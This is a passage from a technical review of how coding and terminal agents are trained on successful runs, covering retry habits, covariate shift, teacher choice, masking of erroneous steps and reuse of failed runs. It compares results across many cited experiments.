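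If this student also stopped after three tries, it would succeed 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the original agent, and its average number of tries would rise from 1.2 to 1.8. But the data doesn't teach it to stop there, because no kept run contains a third failure. What the student does after a third failure depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises from the first two.

The kept runs also include no examples of an agent rightly giving up. Some tasks may be impossible, for instance because the issue leaves out essential information. An agent that says so and stops gets a reward of 0, the same as an agent that submits a broken patch, and the filter removes both runs.

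The most important assumption is that the agent reliably detects its failures. When the tests are hidden, it has to rely on its own scripts and the project's existing tests. If it misses a failure and submits a bad patch, the filter removes the run, so the training data still contains no example of quitting after a visible failure.

False alarms can change the result. Suppose that 10% of correct first patches look like failures, perhaps because an unrelated test was already broken. Suppose also that 70% of these runs submit anyway, and the other 30% retry and still end with a correct patch. The filter keeps all of them because their final patches are correct. About a third of the kept runs with an apparent first failure submit without retrying, so the student learns to retry only about two-thirds of the time.

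The derivation also assumes that tries are independent, whereas a real agent may learn something from a failed try or leave the code in a worse state. It assumes the same retry rate on easy and hard tasks, equal numbers of attempts at both, and a student that learns one rule for both. Finally, it assumes that an agent that decides to retry sticks with that decision. If each failure instead led to a fresh 30% chance of another try, 7.4% of the kept runs would contain a retry, or 13.0% with equal weighting, but every failure in a kept run would still be followed by another try.

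### Copying a teacher

The target formula describes what to do after histories that occur in the training runs. When a student works on its own, its actions create the histories. If it opens the wrong file, it may reach a point that is rare in the teacher's runs, where it has little to imitate and is more likely to deviate again. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in training and in use, with errors that compound over the run. Even a 1% chance of deviating at each step would put at least one deviation in 26% of 30-step runs and 55% of 80-step runs.

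Russo derives an upper limit on the damage for settings where the same action always has the same result, which is roughly true of commands in a container. The student's success rate can differ from the target's by at most the square root of half its total excess loss over the run. An excess loss of 0.01 per step means the student gives the recorded actions about 1% less probability than the target does. Over 19 steps, the average length of a successful SWE-Gym run, the limit is 31 percentage points. The real gap may be much smaller, but the limit guarantees little even when the student closely matches the target at each step.

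*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the mismatch in coding agents. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two SWE-smith students trained on its runs, using 50 runs from each model on ten tasks. A separate model converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content. The distance between student and teacher histories dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Different samples of the teacher's runs stayed close together.

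This confirms that the histories diverge, but it does not show that the divergence causes failures. A history includes everything that came before, so one early difference remains in all later measurements.

The remedy they tried gives better evidence. The student begins a run, and the teacher takes over at a randomly chosen turn, no later than the thirtieth, and finishes it. If the patch passes the tests, the student trains on the teacher's part of the run. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and then the teacher found and fixed it. These runs show the teacher recovering from situations the student actually gets into.

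The 32-billion-parameter student in this experiment started at 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 ordinary runs from Claude raised its score to 36.0%. Training instead on 961 takeover runs and 2,000 ordinary ones raised it to 40.0%, which is 20 more tasks solved with slightly less data. This is reasonably good evidence that unfamiliar situations limit how well ordinary imitation works, although the comparison does not separate the effect of recovery from that of other differences between the two sets of runs.

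The teacher's quality also limits how good the student can become. Shen and colleagues argue that a student can exceed its teacher only slightly, so the builders of the strongest models may have no teacher good enough to help them. In principle, a model that trains on its own runs avoids this limit, and it also learns from the situations its own actions lead to.

### Training a model on its own runs

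Self-training removes the mismatch between teacher and student, but the early results for software agents were poor. Pan and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter agent on the 491 teacher runs, then had it attempt every SWE-Gym task six times. About 6% of the attempts succeeded, which gave 868 runs. They then trained the base model on these 868 runs and the original 491. The resulting agent scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 15.3% for the agent trained on the teacher runs alone.

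The proof that imitating successes cannot lower the success rate does not rule out this result, because it assumes a student that matches its target exactly after every history. A real student has to generalise from a limited set of runs to new tasks, and here 64% of those runs came from a weak agent that had solved few tasks. The added runs may have over-represented easy tasks or taught the student some of the weak agent's bad habits. The experiment changed both the mix and the number of runs, so the cause is unclear. Pan and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model or a more advanced RL method might do better.

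Lauffer and colleagues saw a similar pattern on SWE-smith tasks. Training their 32-billion-parameter student on its own successful runs severely reduced its score, even when they first removed runs with obvious repetition. Their 7-billion-parameter student gained little or nothing.

When the larger student trained on its own opening steps in the takeover runs as well as the teacher's continuation, it scored 31.8% instead of 40.0%, which wiped out almost all of the benefit. Including those steps made no difference for the smaller student. The teacher finished the work and may have had to undo the student's mistakes, so a run's success is weak evidence that the student's opening steps were good.

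Self-training did somewhat better in Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads the model through a fixed workflow. Its shorter runs and fewer possible actions leave less room for errors to accumulate. Pan and colleagues ran two rounds of iterated RFT in this scaffold, on the same 230 tasks they used to test the cap per task. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Lite, including the share of runs that ended with an empty patch.

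| | 7B: solved | 7B: empty patch | 32B: solved | 32B: empty patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.0% | 56.3% | 19.0% | 24.3% |
| After round 1 | 9.0% | 29.0% | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| After round 2 | 10.0% | 23.3% | 19.7% | 9.7% |

The smaller model solved nine more of the 300 tasks after two rounds. The larger one solved two more, which could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues found that further rounds added almost nothing. They trained the larger model with a method that uses less compute and adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so the results for the two sizes are not strictly comparable.

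An empty patch can never pass the tests, so no kept run ends with one, and training pushes the probability of submitting one toward 0. After two rounds, the larger model submitted about 44 fewer empty patches on the 300 tasks but solved only two more. It had learned to avoid an action that always fails, but most of the patches it submitted instead were wrong.

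## Reproducing, editing and testing: the debugging routine agents copy

RFT trains on every step of a successful run, so a student should learn the teacher's way of searching, reproducing bugs and testing along with its fixes. Several experiments confirm this, but it is harder to establish whether the copied routine helps the student solve more tasks.

### How the wording of an issue removed a habit

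The clearest case is SWE-smith, in which Yang and colleagues took 600 tasks made by undoing old code changes and described each in four ways: with the original issue text, with an issue written by a language model, with a fixed template, and with the code and output of a failing test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted every version. The team then trained four 7-billion-parameter students, each on 259 successful runs from one version, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified.

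The student trained on model-written issues tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of its 500 runs, while the student whose training issues contained the failing test did so in only 127. The second student learned to skip writing a reproduction script from its teacher, Claude, which skipped it because the failing test already made the bug appear.

On SWE-bench, however, the issue does not contain the hidden test, so the student was skipping the script even though the reason for skipping it no longer held. The RFT target would lead us to expect this, since the issue text is part of the history. To learn to skip the script only when the issue contains a test, the student would also need training runs on issues without one, and it had none.

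The prompt doesn't explain the gap, because both students worked in SWE-agent, whose prompt sets out a short plan that includes reproducing the bug. The student trained on failing tests skipped that step in about three-quarters of its runs.

Fixed templates made the teacher's runs more alike. Claude's runs on the template issues contained 379 distinct actions, 31% fewer than the 550 in its runs on model-written issues. Yang and colleagues counted actions in the training data, so the counts don't measure how varied the student's behaviour was.

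| Issue text in training | Teacher's successful runs | Student's resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original issue | 319 | 7.8% (±1.8) |
| Written by a language model | 328 | 7.7% (±1.5) |
| Code and output of a failing test | 390 | 7.3% (±1.9) |
| Fixed template | 259 | 6.4% (±1.5) |

Yang and colleagues blame the missing reproduction scripts for the lower score of the student trained on failing tests. But the drop from 7.7% to 7.3% is only two tasks out of 500, well within the margin of error. The other student reproduced bugs three times as often and solved about the same number of tasks. Reproduction could still have a modest benefit that would easily go unnoticed here, because students this weak fail most tasks whatever routine they follow.

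### Habits that come from a particular teacher

The larger SWE-smith student also resembles its teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 by the 32-billion-parameter student. The student used every type of action that Claude used, but its choices were more predictable, with 0.41 bits less entropy. Some of this difference may reflect the student's tendency to repeat commands.

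The same paper suggests that following the teacher's procedure more closely could raise a student's success rate. Successful student runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, compared with 19.3% for failed runs, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence for that claim.

Comparing one student with one teacher also doesn't show whether the student had the same habits before training. *CyberForge* (2026), which trains cybersecurity agents, avoids this problem by training the same base models separately on runs from a GPT teacher and a Gemma teacher. The GPT teacher often made an edit and checked it in a single step. After training on its runs, a 12-billion-parameter student did this 55% of the time, up from 7%, and a 31-billion-parameter student did it 22% of the time, up from 9%. Students of the same sizes trained on the Gemma teacher's runs showed no such shift. Since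 the base models were the same, the habit must have come from the GPT teacher's runs.

### The best solver was the worst teacher

If students copy procedures, a teacher's way of working could matter as much as its score. In one case in Open-SWE-Traces, the higher-scoring teacher produced the weaker student. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examined the question directly with four teachers.

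Their agents work in a terminal on jobs such as repairing a package installation or converting a file, rather than on GitHub issues. Claude Opus 4.6 turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks, writing the instructions, input files, reference solution and tests for each. About 15,400 of the 36,800 candidate tasks passed an automatic check that the reference solution satisfied the tests.

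The four teachers then attempted these tasks in the same scaffold. Yang, Tao and colleagues took 8,100 successful runs per teacher from tasks that all four had solved, and trained two Qwen3 models on each teacher's runs. They scored the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and averaged three trials. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 3.4%.

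| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per training run | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

At both sizes, the weakest students were trained on runs from Claude, by far the best solver of the four teachers, and the strongest on runs from DeepSeek, the worst solver. Neither the filter nor the choice of tasks can explain this, because every training run had passed its tests and all four teachers were given the same tasks.

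DeepSeek's runs were also the longest, so the students may simply have benefited from longer examples, or from seeing the teacher recover from more errors. To test both explanations, Yang, Tao and colleagues had DeepSeek attempt each of 1,100 hard tasks five times, and compared its shortest successful run on each task with its longest. The longest runs averaged 12.2 turns, 3.8 of them with errors, while the shortest averaged 8.9 turns, 2.7 with errors. The 32B student scored 12.7% after training on the longest runs and 13.9% after training on the shortest.

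Next, they kept only the 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's run had produced an error message. DeepSeek's 32B student still came first with 19.1%, followed by GLM's with 15.4%, Qwen's with 11.2% and Claude's with 10.5%. Although this removed almost 80% of the training data, DeepSeek's student lost only 1.5 points, while the others lost between four and six.

Yang, Tao and colleagues conclude that neither length nor error recovery is decisive. Their evidence is fairly convincing on error recovery but weaker on length, because the first test compared long and short runs by a single teacher, and the second left DeepSeek's runs almost twice as long as Claude's (5.4 turns versus 2.9). In the main experiment, the DeepSeek student trained on about 59,000 turns and the Claude student on about 31,000. More turns give the student more examples of what to do next, even if lengthening a given teacher's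 runs doesn't help.

### Is it the habit of looking first?

Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute the result to what they call environment-grounded supervision, which means training on runs that show the teacher inspecting files and settings, acting, checking whether the action had the intended effect, and adjusting. A student can copy this routine because each step appears as a command and its output. If the teacher instead guesses a file's contents correctly and edits it without looking, the run shows only the edit.

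They measure one part of this with the targeted observation ratio, the share of a run's actions that follow an inspection of a related file or folder, such as running a script after reading it. The ratio was 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen, 7.3% for GLM and 13.4% for DeepSeek, and the scores of the teachers' 32B students rank in the same order. With only four teachers, two unrelated rankings would match exactly about one time in 24.

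The RFT target reflects how often an action works for the teacher, which could make a strong teacher's shortcuts harmful to a student. Suppose a teacher edits a configuration file without reading it and guesses its contents correctly 95% of the time. Nearly all of those runs pass, so the filter removes few examples of the shortcut, and nothing in the training data corrects for the difference in ability between teacher and student. A student that copies the shortcut but guesses correctly only half the time will often fail, even though reading the file first would have taken only one command.

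In the first of several tests of their explanation, Yang, Tao and colleagues used loss masking on the inspection-only turns in DeepSeek's runs. The student still read these turns but was not trained to produce them. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%. The researchers take this as direct evidence that students benefit from learning to inspect.

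But this masking also removed about 40% of the turns the student trained on, so the student would probably have done somewhat worse whatever those turns contained. The masked DeepSeek runs still had more trained turns than Claude's (4.4 against 3.8) and a higher observation ratio (5.3% against 2.5%), yet they produced weaker students, so masking that many turns seems to be harmful in itself.

A second masking experiment dealt with the problem by holding the number of trained turns at 6.5 per run. The 32B student scored 19.7% when Yang, Tao and colleagues masked unrelated inspections, 19.1% when they masked inspections at random, and 17.2% (17.6% in their text) when they masked inspections related to a later action. This comparison is much fairer, but the effect is much smaller, about two points.

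They also sorted DeepSeek's successful runs on the same hard tasks by observation ratio. With 1,100 runs in each set, the 32B student scored 14.6% when trained on high-ratio runs, 13.8% on randomly selected ones and 11.8% on low-ratio ones.

In the most useful test, Yang, Tao and colleagues told Claude to inspect the environment and relevant files thoroughly before changing anything, then collected new runs on the same 8,100 tasks. Claude's observation ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, closing about four-fifths of the gap to DeepSeek's student. The instruction probably made the runs longer too, so inspection may not explain the whole gain, but this is good evidence that a teacher's habits affect how much a student learns from it.

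After training on 2,500 runs in which DeepSeek had failed the task, the 32B student scored 16.1%, slightly more than the student trained on 8,100 successful Claude runs. Since the failed runs contained no working final solutions, the student must have learned from something else in them. It may have learned from DeepSeek's inspection habit (the observation ratio in these runs was 14.1%), from partial solutions, or from practice with the scaffold's command format. The 8B student reached only 3.5%, one point above its score before training, so the benefit seems to depend on the student's ability.

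Other differences between the teachers remain unexplained. DeepSeek's runs were the hardest for the 32B student to imitate, with a final training loss of 0.183, compared with 0.063 to 0.070 for the other three. Yang, Tao and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek's inspection habit was so unlike the student's behaviour. But in this scaffold the teacher also writes an analysis and a plan at every turn, and the loss includes that text. DeepSeek's reasoning may have been more instructive than Claude's, or just more varied.

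Claude's runs may also have been unusually short because Claude had written the tasks. A model may find it easy to guess a file layout that it invented. This is conjecture, but an experiment with tasks from another source could test it.

The experiments support the claim that learning to inspect first helps these students, probably by a few points, but they don't establish that it explains the whole difference between the teachers. *AutoMaster* (2026) turns the same idea into a training method. An automated agent reads runs by the teacher and the student, looks for bad habits and for useful ones that the teacher rarely shows, and writes instructions to change the teacher's behaviour before the teacher produces the training runs.

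### Does the routine help agents solve tasks?

Checking before acting would probably help. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed terminal runs by seven models in three scaffolds and identified the error that decided each failure. The most common kind, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed without an error message. GPT-5 assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the mistake came 21 steps later, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. Listing the current folder would have exposed the mistake immediately.

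However, Zhao, Li and colleagues knew how the runs ended when they labelled these errors. They studied the decisive errors in failed runs, so they didn't count agents' unverified assumptions that turned out to be right. Checks aren't always useful either, since in 28% of the failed runs the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared successful and unsuccessful agents more broadly. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents, all on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Using the same tasks for every agent matters because hard tasks change how agents behave. For example, failed runs are shorter than successful ones when agents are compared on the same task, the reverse of the usual finding.

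Agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of +0.68 across the 19 agents. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the agents in the same order.) Agents that devoted more of their first ten steps to editing tended to solve fewer tasks (−0.78), while those that devoted more of all their steps to validation, such as running tests or a reproduction script, tended to solve more (+0.50).

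Differences in model strength can explain these correlations. Task difficulty is ruled out because all the agents attempted the same tasks. The agent built on Claude 3 Opus edited straight away and solved 15.1% of them, while agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 read first and solved nearly 80%. The newer model is better at almost everything, so the figures don't show what would happen if the older one waited longer before editing.

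An agent can also do well without heavy validation. One agent in the study, which combined the Trae scaffold with the model Doubao, spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and solved 78.5% of the tasks. The top agent spent 39.3% of its steps on validation and solved 79.2%.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents hardly adapted these habits to the task. In the six agents they examined most closely, the timing of the first edit and the share of validation were about the same for small and large patches. An agent that follows a fixed routine will sometimes check too much on easy tasks and too little on hard ones.

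The largest study of this kind gives even stronger evidence that different routines can work. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs by 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. They found 60 pairs of combinations that used the same scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent on exploration and the number of test runs. All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two measures, and 58 on at least three. When they split a single agent's runs into two halves, the halves differed on three or more measures less than 1% of the time.

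On one task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in all five attempts. Claude averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while GPT averaged 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs. At least strong models, then, can solve the same task with very different amounts of testing.

Badertdinov and Golubev show that agents with similar scores can follow different routines, but not that the routine has no effect. They did not test which habits are associated with success, and they matched the pairs on overall solve rate, though two agents with the same rate may solve different tasks.

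To test whether a habit causes success, researchers have to change the habit and keep the model the same. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They changed the prompts of four strong models to encourage or discourage writing new test files, and compared the results with each model's original runs on SWE-bench Verified.

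| Model | Change to the prompt | Tasks on which the habit changed as intended | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write test files | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Don't write test files | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

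None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 went from writing test files on 2.4% of tasks to writing them on nearly all, but it still solved 359 tasks, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. The two models that wrote fewer tests read far less text as a result.

The result is less clear for those two models. Together they lost 113 tasks that they had solved before and gained 91. Either chance or a small benefit from testing could explain that gap. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that the agents work equally well without new tests. They ran each prompt only once per task, and some of the original runs used a different release of the scaffold.

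The experiment also leaves much of the debugging routine in place. An agent that wrote no test file could still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code in the terminal. The count of test files relied on names such as `test_fix.py`, so it missed a reproduction script called `reproduce.py`. All four models were also far stronger than most RFT students, which make more mistakes and might gain more from checking their work.

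Comparing two trained students doesn't settle the matter either, because training changes many habits together. *SWE-Trail* (2026) trained 124-billion-parameter students on runs collected in two ways. On a multilingual benchmark, the students trained on runs from the improved method took about 78 actions per run, and the others about 85. The paper notes that such differences don't show what caused the improvement in solved tasks.

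An agent can follow the routine well and still fail because it has misunderstood the problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only small patches but none of the 19 agents solved. The best agents found the right file in all 12, and their fixes passed the agents' own tests.

One of these tasks concerned Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution for display and then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reloaded the figure. The correct three-line patch restored the original value before saving. The best agent instead edited four files to stop the display code from doubling the value. In 10 of the 12 tasks, the agent made this kind of mistake, changing the wrong part of the program or misjudging how far the fix should reach. Its own tests could not reveal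 the mistake because it had written them with the same misunderstanding.

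## Mistakes inside successful runs, and lessons from failed ones

Successful runs contain mistakes too, and RFT trains the student to reproduce them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a critic model, Claude Sonnet 4, to label every step in 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed SWE-smith runs. The critic judged 4.1% of the steps in the successful runs harmful, and 7.1% in the failed ones. Runs averaged 22 steps in a small sample that the researchers labelled by hand. At that length, a successful run would contain almost one harmful step on average.

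The real figure is probably higher. In the hand-labelled sample, the critic caught only 28% of the steps that people marked as harmful, and 40% of its "harmful" labels were wrong. If it made errors at the same rates across the whole dataset, about 9% of steps in successful runs and about 15% of steps in failed runs were harmful.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that a student can learn invented reasoning, needless searching or repeated commands even from a run that ends in a correct patch, because it learns to imitate every response. But some of these runs also show the teacher noticing a mistake and repairing it, which the student may need to learn, so builders would like to teach the repair without teaching the mistake.

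### Which steps the student trains on

This invented run on the Django username issue contains two mistakes. The file the agent needs has 25 lines, and the installed version of Python does not accept `\z` in a regular expression.

1. The agent asks to see lines 1 to 100 of the file. The viewer rejects the request because the file is too short.
2. It asks for lines 1 to 25 and gets them.
3. It runs a reproduction script, which stops with an error because the validator accepted a username that ends in a line break. The bug is real.
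4. It replaces `$` with `\z`, confusing it with `\Z`. The editor accepts the change.
5. It runs the script again, and Python reports that `\z` is not valid.
6. It changes `\z` to `\Z`, and the finished patch passes the hidden tests.

The table shows which steps the student would train on under four methods. "Trained" means the thought and command in that step count towards the loss.

| Step | RFT | Mask steps that return an error | Mask steps that are mistakes | Keep only error-free runs |
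|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for too many lines | Trained | Masked | Masked | Dropped |
| 2. Ask for the right lines | Trained | Trained | Trained | Dropped |
| 3. Reproduce the bug | Trained | Masked | Trained | Dropped |
| 4. Make the wrong edit | Trained | Trained | Masked | Dropped |
| 5. Run the script again | Trained | Masked | Trained | Dropped |
| 6. Correct the edit | Trained | Trained | Trained | Dropped |

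RFT trains the student to write `\z` after reading the file, and then to correct it after reading Python's error message, so the student learns both to make the mistake and to recover from it. If the mistakes are masked, the student still reads the bad edit before training on the correction, so it learns to recover without being trained to make the mistake. Keeping only error-free runs excludes this run altogether, so the student learns nothing from it about what to do after an error.

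Error messages don't reliably show which steps were wrong. In this run, Python reports the problem only when the agent runs the script, one step after the bad edit. A program that masks every step that produces an error message would train the student on the bad edit and mask the check that exposed it.

Masking also changes the policy that a perfect student would learn. At any history, the masked actions drop out and the others grow in proportion to fill the gap. For every unmasked action, the target becomes

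π(a | h) = μ(a | h) × P(success | h, a) / (the sum of this product over all unmasked actions).

Suppose the teacher requests invalid lines in 10% of its file views, and each of these requests wastes one step without affecting the result. The RFT target keeps the mistake rate at 10%, while masking these requests lowers it to 0. A real student gets a weaker signal, because long histories seldom repeat and masked steps add nothing to the loss. It learns to avoid the mistake only from similar situations in which the teacher acted correctly.

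### Masking by error message

The simplest masking rule is to mask commands that the scaffold can't read. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues at Nebius (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,548 of its own successful runs to prepare it for online RL. The untrained model often wrote badly formatted commands, so they masked every step that had triggered a formatting error. This is a sensible precaution in self-training, where RFT would otherwise preserve most of the model's harmless bad habits. The model's score rose from about 11% to about 20%, but they report no version without masking, so it's unclear how much the masking contributed.

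*Let It Flow* (2025), which describes an agent model called ROME, extends the rule to any step that triggers an error while a tool is running. Its reasons are that ordinary fine-tuning reinforces failure-prone behaviour and that masking makes training more stable.

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in *SWE-Lego*. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 18,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. A program searched the environment's replies for error messages and masked the steps that had caused them. They trained each model with and without masking, and with and without a curriculum that started with short runs and added longer ones later. The table gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified.

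| Student | Curriculum | Without masking | With masking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No | 39.4% | 41.8% | +2.4 |
| 8B | Yes | 40.2% | 42.2% | +2.0 |
| 32B | No | 48.8% | 51.8% | +3.0 |
| 32B | Yes | 50.4% | 52.6% | +2.2 |

Each gain is only 10 to 15 tasks out of 500, which could be chance in a single comparison. Slinko and colleagues found that two tests of the same trained model can differ by as much as 4.8 points. But masking helped by a similar amount in all four of SWE-Lego's comparisons, so the benefit is probably real.

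Tao and colleagues say that masking improves both the student's actions and its ability to recover from errors. The scores don't show whether it improves both, since a student that only wrote fewer invalid commands would also solve more tasks. Some of these errors can be fixed without masking. The teacher often asked for line ranges in the wrong format or beyond the end of the file, and Tao and colleagues had the scaffold correct these requests automatically. On 100 tasks, this cut the average run from 66.6 turns to 62.5.

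### Should failing tests count as errors?

A working reproduction script always fails on the original code, because its purpose is to trigger the bug. If a builder masks every step that returns an error, the student never trains on running a working reproduction script before the fix. The loss then includes only the pre-fix runs in which the script failed to show the bug. With enough data, the target probability of running a working script at that point would be 0. The same problem affects runs of the project's own tests that reveal a faulty patch.

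SWE-Lego is inconsistent about this. Its introduction lists failing tests among the errors to mask, but its method section exempts errors that come from reproducing bugs or running test files. The method section's version is more detailed and makes more sense, so it is probably what Tao and colleagues did.

The student's failures during training fit that reading. At first, in about 39% of them, the student had not reproduced the bug, either because it didn't try or because it tried and failed. These failures disappeared after the first pass through the data. That would be surprising if the masking had removed every working reproduction script, though the student could also have learned to reproduce bugs from the prompt or its earlier training. Tao and colleagues did not train a student without the exemption, so the harm from masking failing tests follows from the mathematics but has not been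 shown in an experiment.

### Training with and without errors

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether a student needs to see errors at all. It directly compares three of the methods in the first table, though its agents analyse satellite data instead of fixing software. The agents write Python code that calls specialised tools, and the environment reports an error when a call fails or breaks a rule.

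The experiment used three training sets, each with 100 successful runs on each of the same 12 tasks. The first set contained only error-free runs, whose code people had checked by hand. The second contained runs by a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, with its errors and repairs left in. The third contained the same Qwen3-32B runs, but with the steps that had caused errors masked. The students trained on these sets were then tested on 176 other tasks and compared by the share of their actions that triggered an error.

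| Training runs | 4B: solved | 4B: actions with errors | 8B: solved | 8B: actions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| With errors, unmasked | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| With errors, masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

The students trained only on error-free runs made more errors than the untrained models. This is consistent with covariate shift, since their training runs contained no situations that follow a mistake. Students trained on both the errors and the repairs had much lower error rates, so imitating the mistakes did less harm than never seeing a repair.

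Masking gave a further but smaller improvement. It reduced the error rate by 5 or 6 points, and the smaller student solved seven more tasks, while the larger one solved three more.

People had checked and corrected the code in the error-free runs, so the 100 runs on a task may have been much more alike than 100 independent runs by the teacher. With only 12 training tasks, this similarity could also have made them much worse training data. The error rate is also an indirect measure of recovery, because it falls both when an agent makes fewer first mistakes and when it recovers from mistakes sooner.

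The results of the terminal-agent experiment with four teachers were more mixed. When Yang, Tao and colleagues removed every task on which a teacher had encountered an error message, DeepSeek's student did almost as well as before, but the other teachers' students got worse by more. A student can therefore learn a good deal from error-free runs, at least when the teacher's routine is good and the runs are unedited.

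### Using the good steps in failed runs

Masking also allows training on runs that RFT throws away. Slinko and colleagues inspected 20 runs by hand and found that even in failed runs, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. Their method, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, keeps the failed runs, masks the steps that the critic labels harmful, and trains on everything else. The critic's input doesn't include whether the run succeeded. Labelling 5,000 runs cost $660.

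They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on several combinations of SWE-smith runs and tested each one seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training runs | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful (RFT) | 30.9% |
| Both sets, unmasked | 28.5% |
| Both sets, with masking in the failed runs (Step Rejection Fine-Tuning) | 32.2% |
| Both sets, with masking in all runs | 29.4% |

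RFT gained 2.4 points over training on both sets unmasked by discarding the failures, and Step Rejection Fine-Tuning gained 3.7 by masking them. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning therefore beat RFT by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but it used twice as many runs and needed a strong critic. Slinko and colleagues also found that retraining the same model with a different random seed changes the score by 1.1 points on average. The main comparison seems to use one trained model per method, so the advantage over RFT is less certain than the interval suggests.

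They did repeat the training for failed runs alone, with three models trained without masking and two with it. The gain from masking was again small, at 1.1 points, but this interval, 0.4 to 1.8, accounts for differences between training runs, so the result is better evidence that masking helps.

More surprisingly, the students trained only on failures scored 28.5%, just 2.4 points below the student trained on successes, even though they never saw a patch that passed the tests. Most of the improvement over the original 7.0% must come from features that failed runs also contain, such as correct commands, sensible searches and a workable order of steps. This fits the earlier finding that the success filter makes only a small correction to ordinary imitation.

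Masking the successful runs as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, although it affected only about 4% of their steps. Slinko and colleagues do not explain the drop. The critic's instructions may be partly responsible. It has to imagine the shortest correct solution and mark steps that move away from it, including opening an irrelevant file. But an agent often has to open a file to find out that it is irrelevant, so some of the steps the critic labelled harmful in successful runs were probably reasonable exploration. *From Patches to Trajectories* describes the same conflict, in which careful exploration makes runs longer but shortening them encourages leaps that the evidence doesn't support.

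This result appears to conflict with SWE-Lego's, where masking steps in mostly successful runs helped. The results most likely differ because a failed command is easy to identify, while a critic has to guess whether an edit or a search was a mistake. Chance could also explain part of the drop, since the comparison includes only one trained model.

Tao and colleagues reused failed runs without a critic. They added 4,000 runs in which the teacher had found every file that needed changing but had not fixed the bug. The 8-billion-parameter student's score rose from 41.0% to 42.2%. That is a gain of only six tasks, but it is consistent with the idea that a student can learn from a failed run how to find a bug.

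### Tasks that the teacher never solves

A model trained with RFT learns nothing from a task if every run on it fails, no matter how many runs are collected. *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks and had Kimi-K2.6, a strong open model, attempt each one five times. The model failed all five attempts on 832 tasks, about a third of the total.

FailForge tries to turn some of these tasks into successful runs. For each task:

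1. An agent reads the five failed runs, their test results and the developers' own fix, and works out what went wrong.
2. It writes a short guide, which Lv and colleagues call a skill. The guide explains when it applies, which principles a correct fix must respect, which errors to avoid and how to investigate. One such principle is to check every place that uses a renamed function, not just the one that raised the error.
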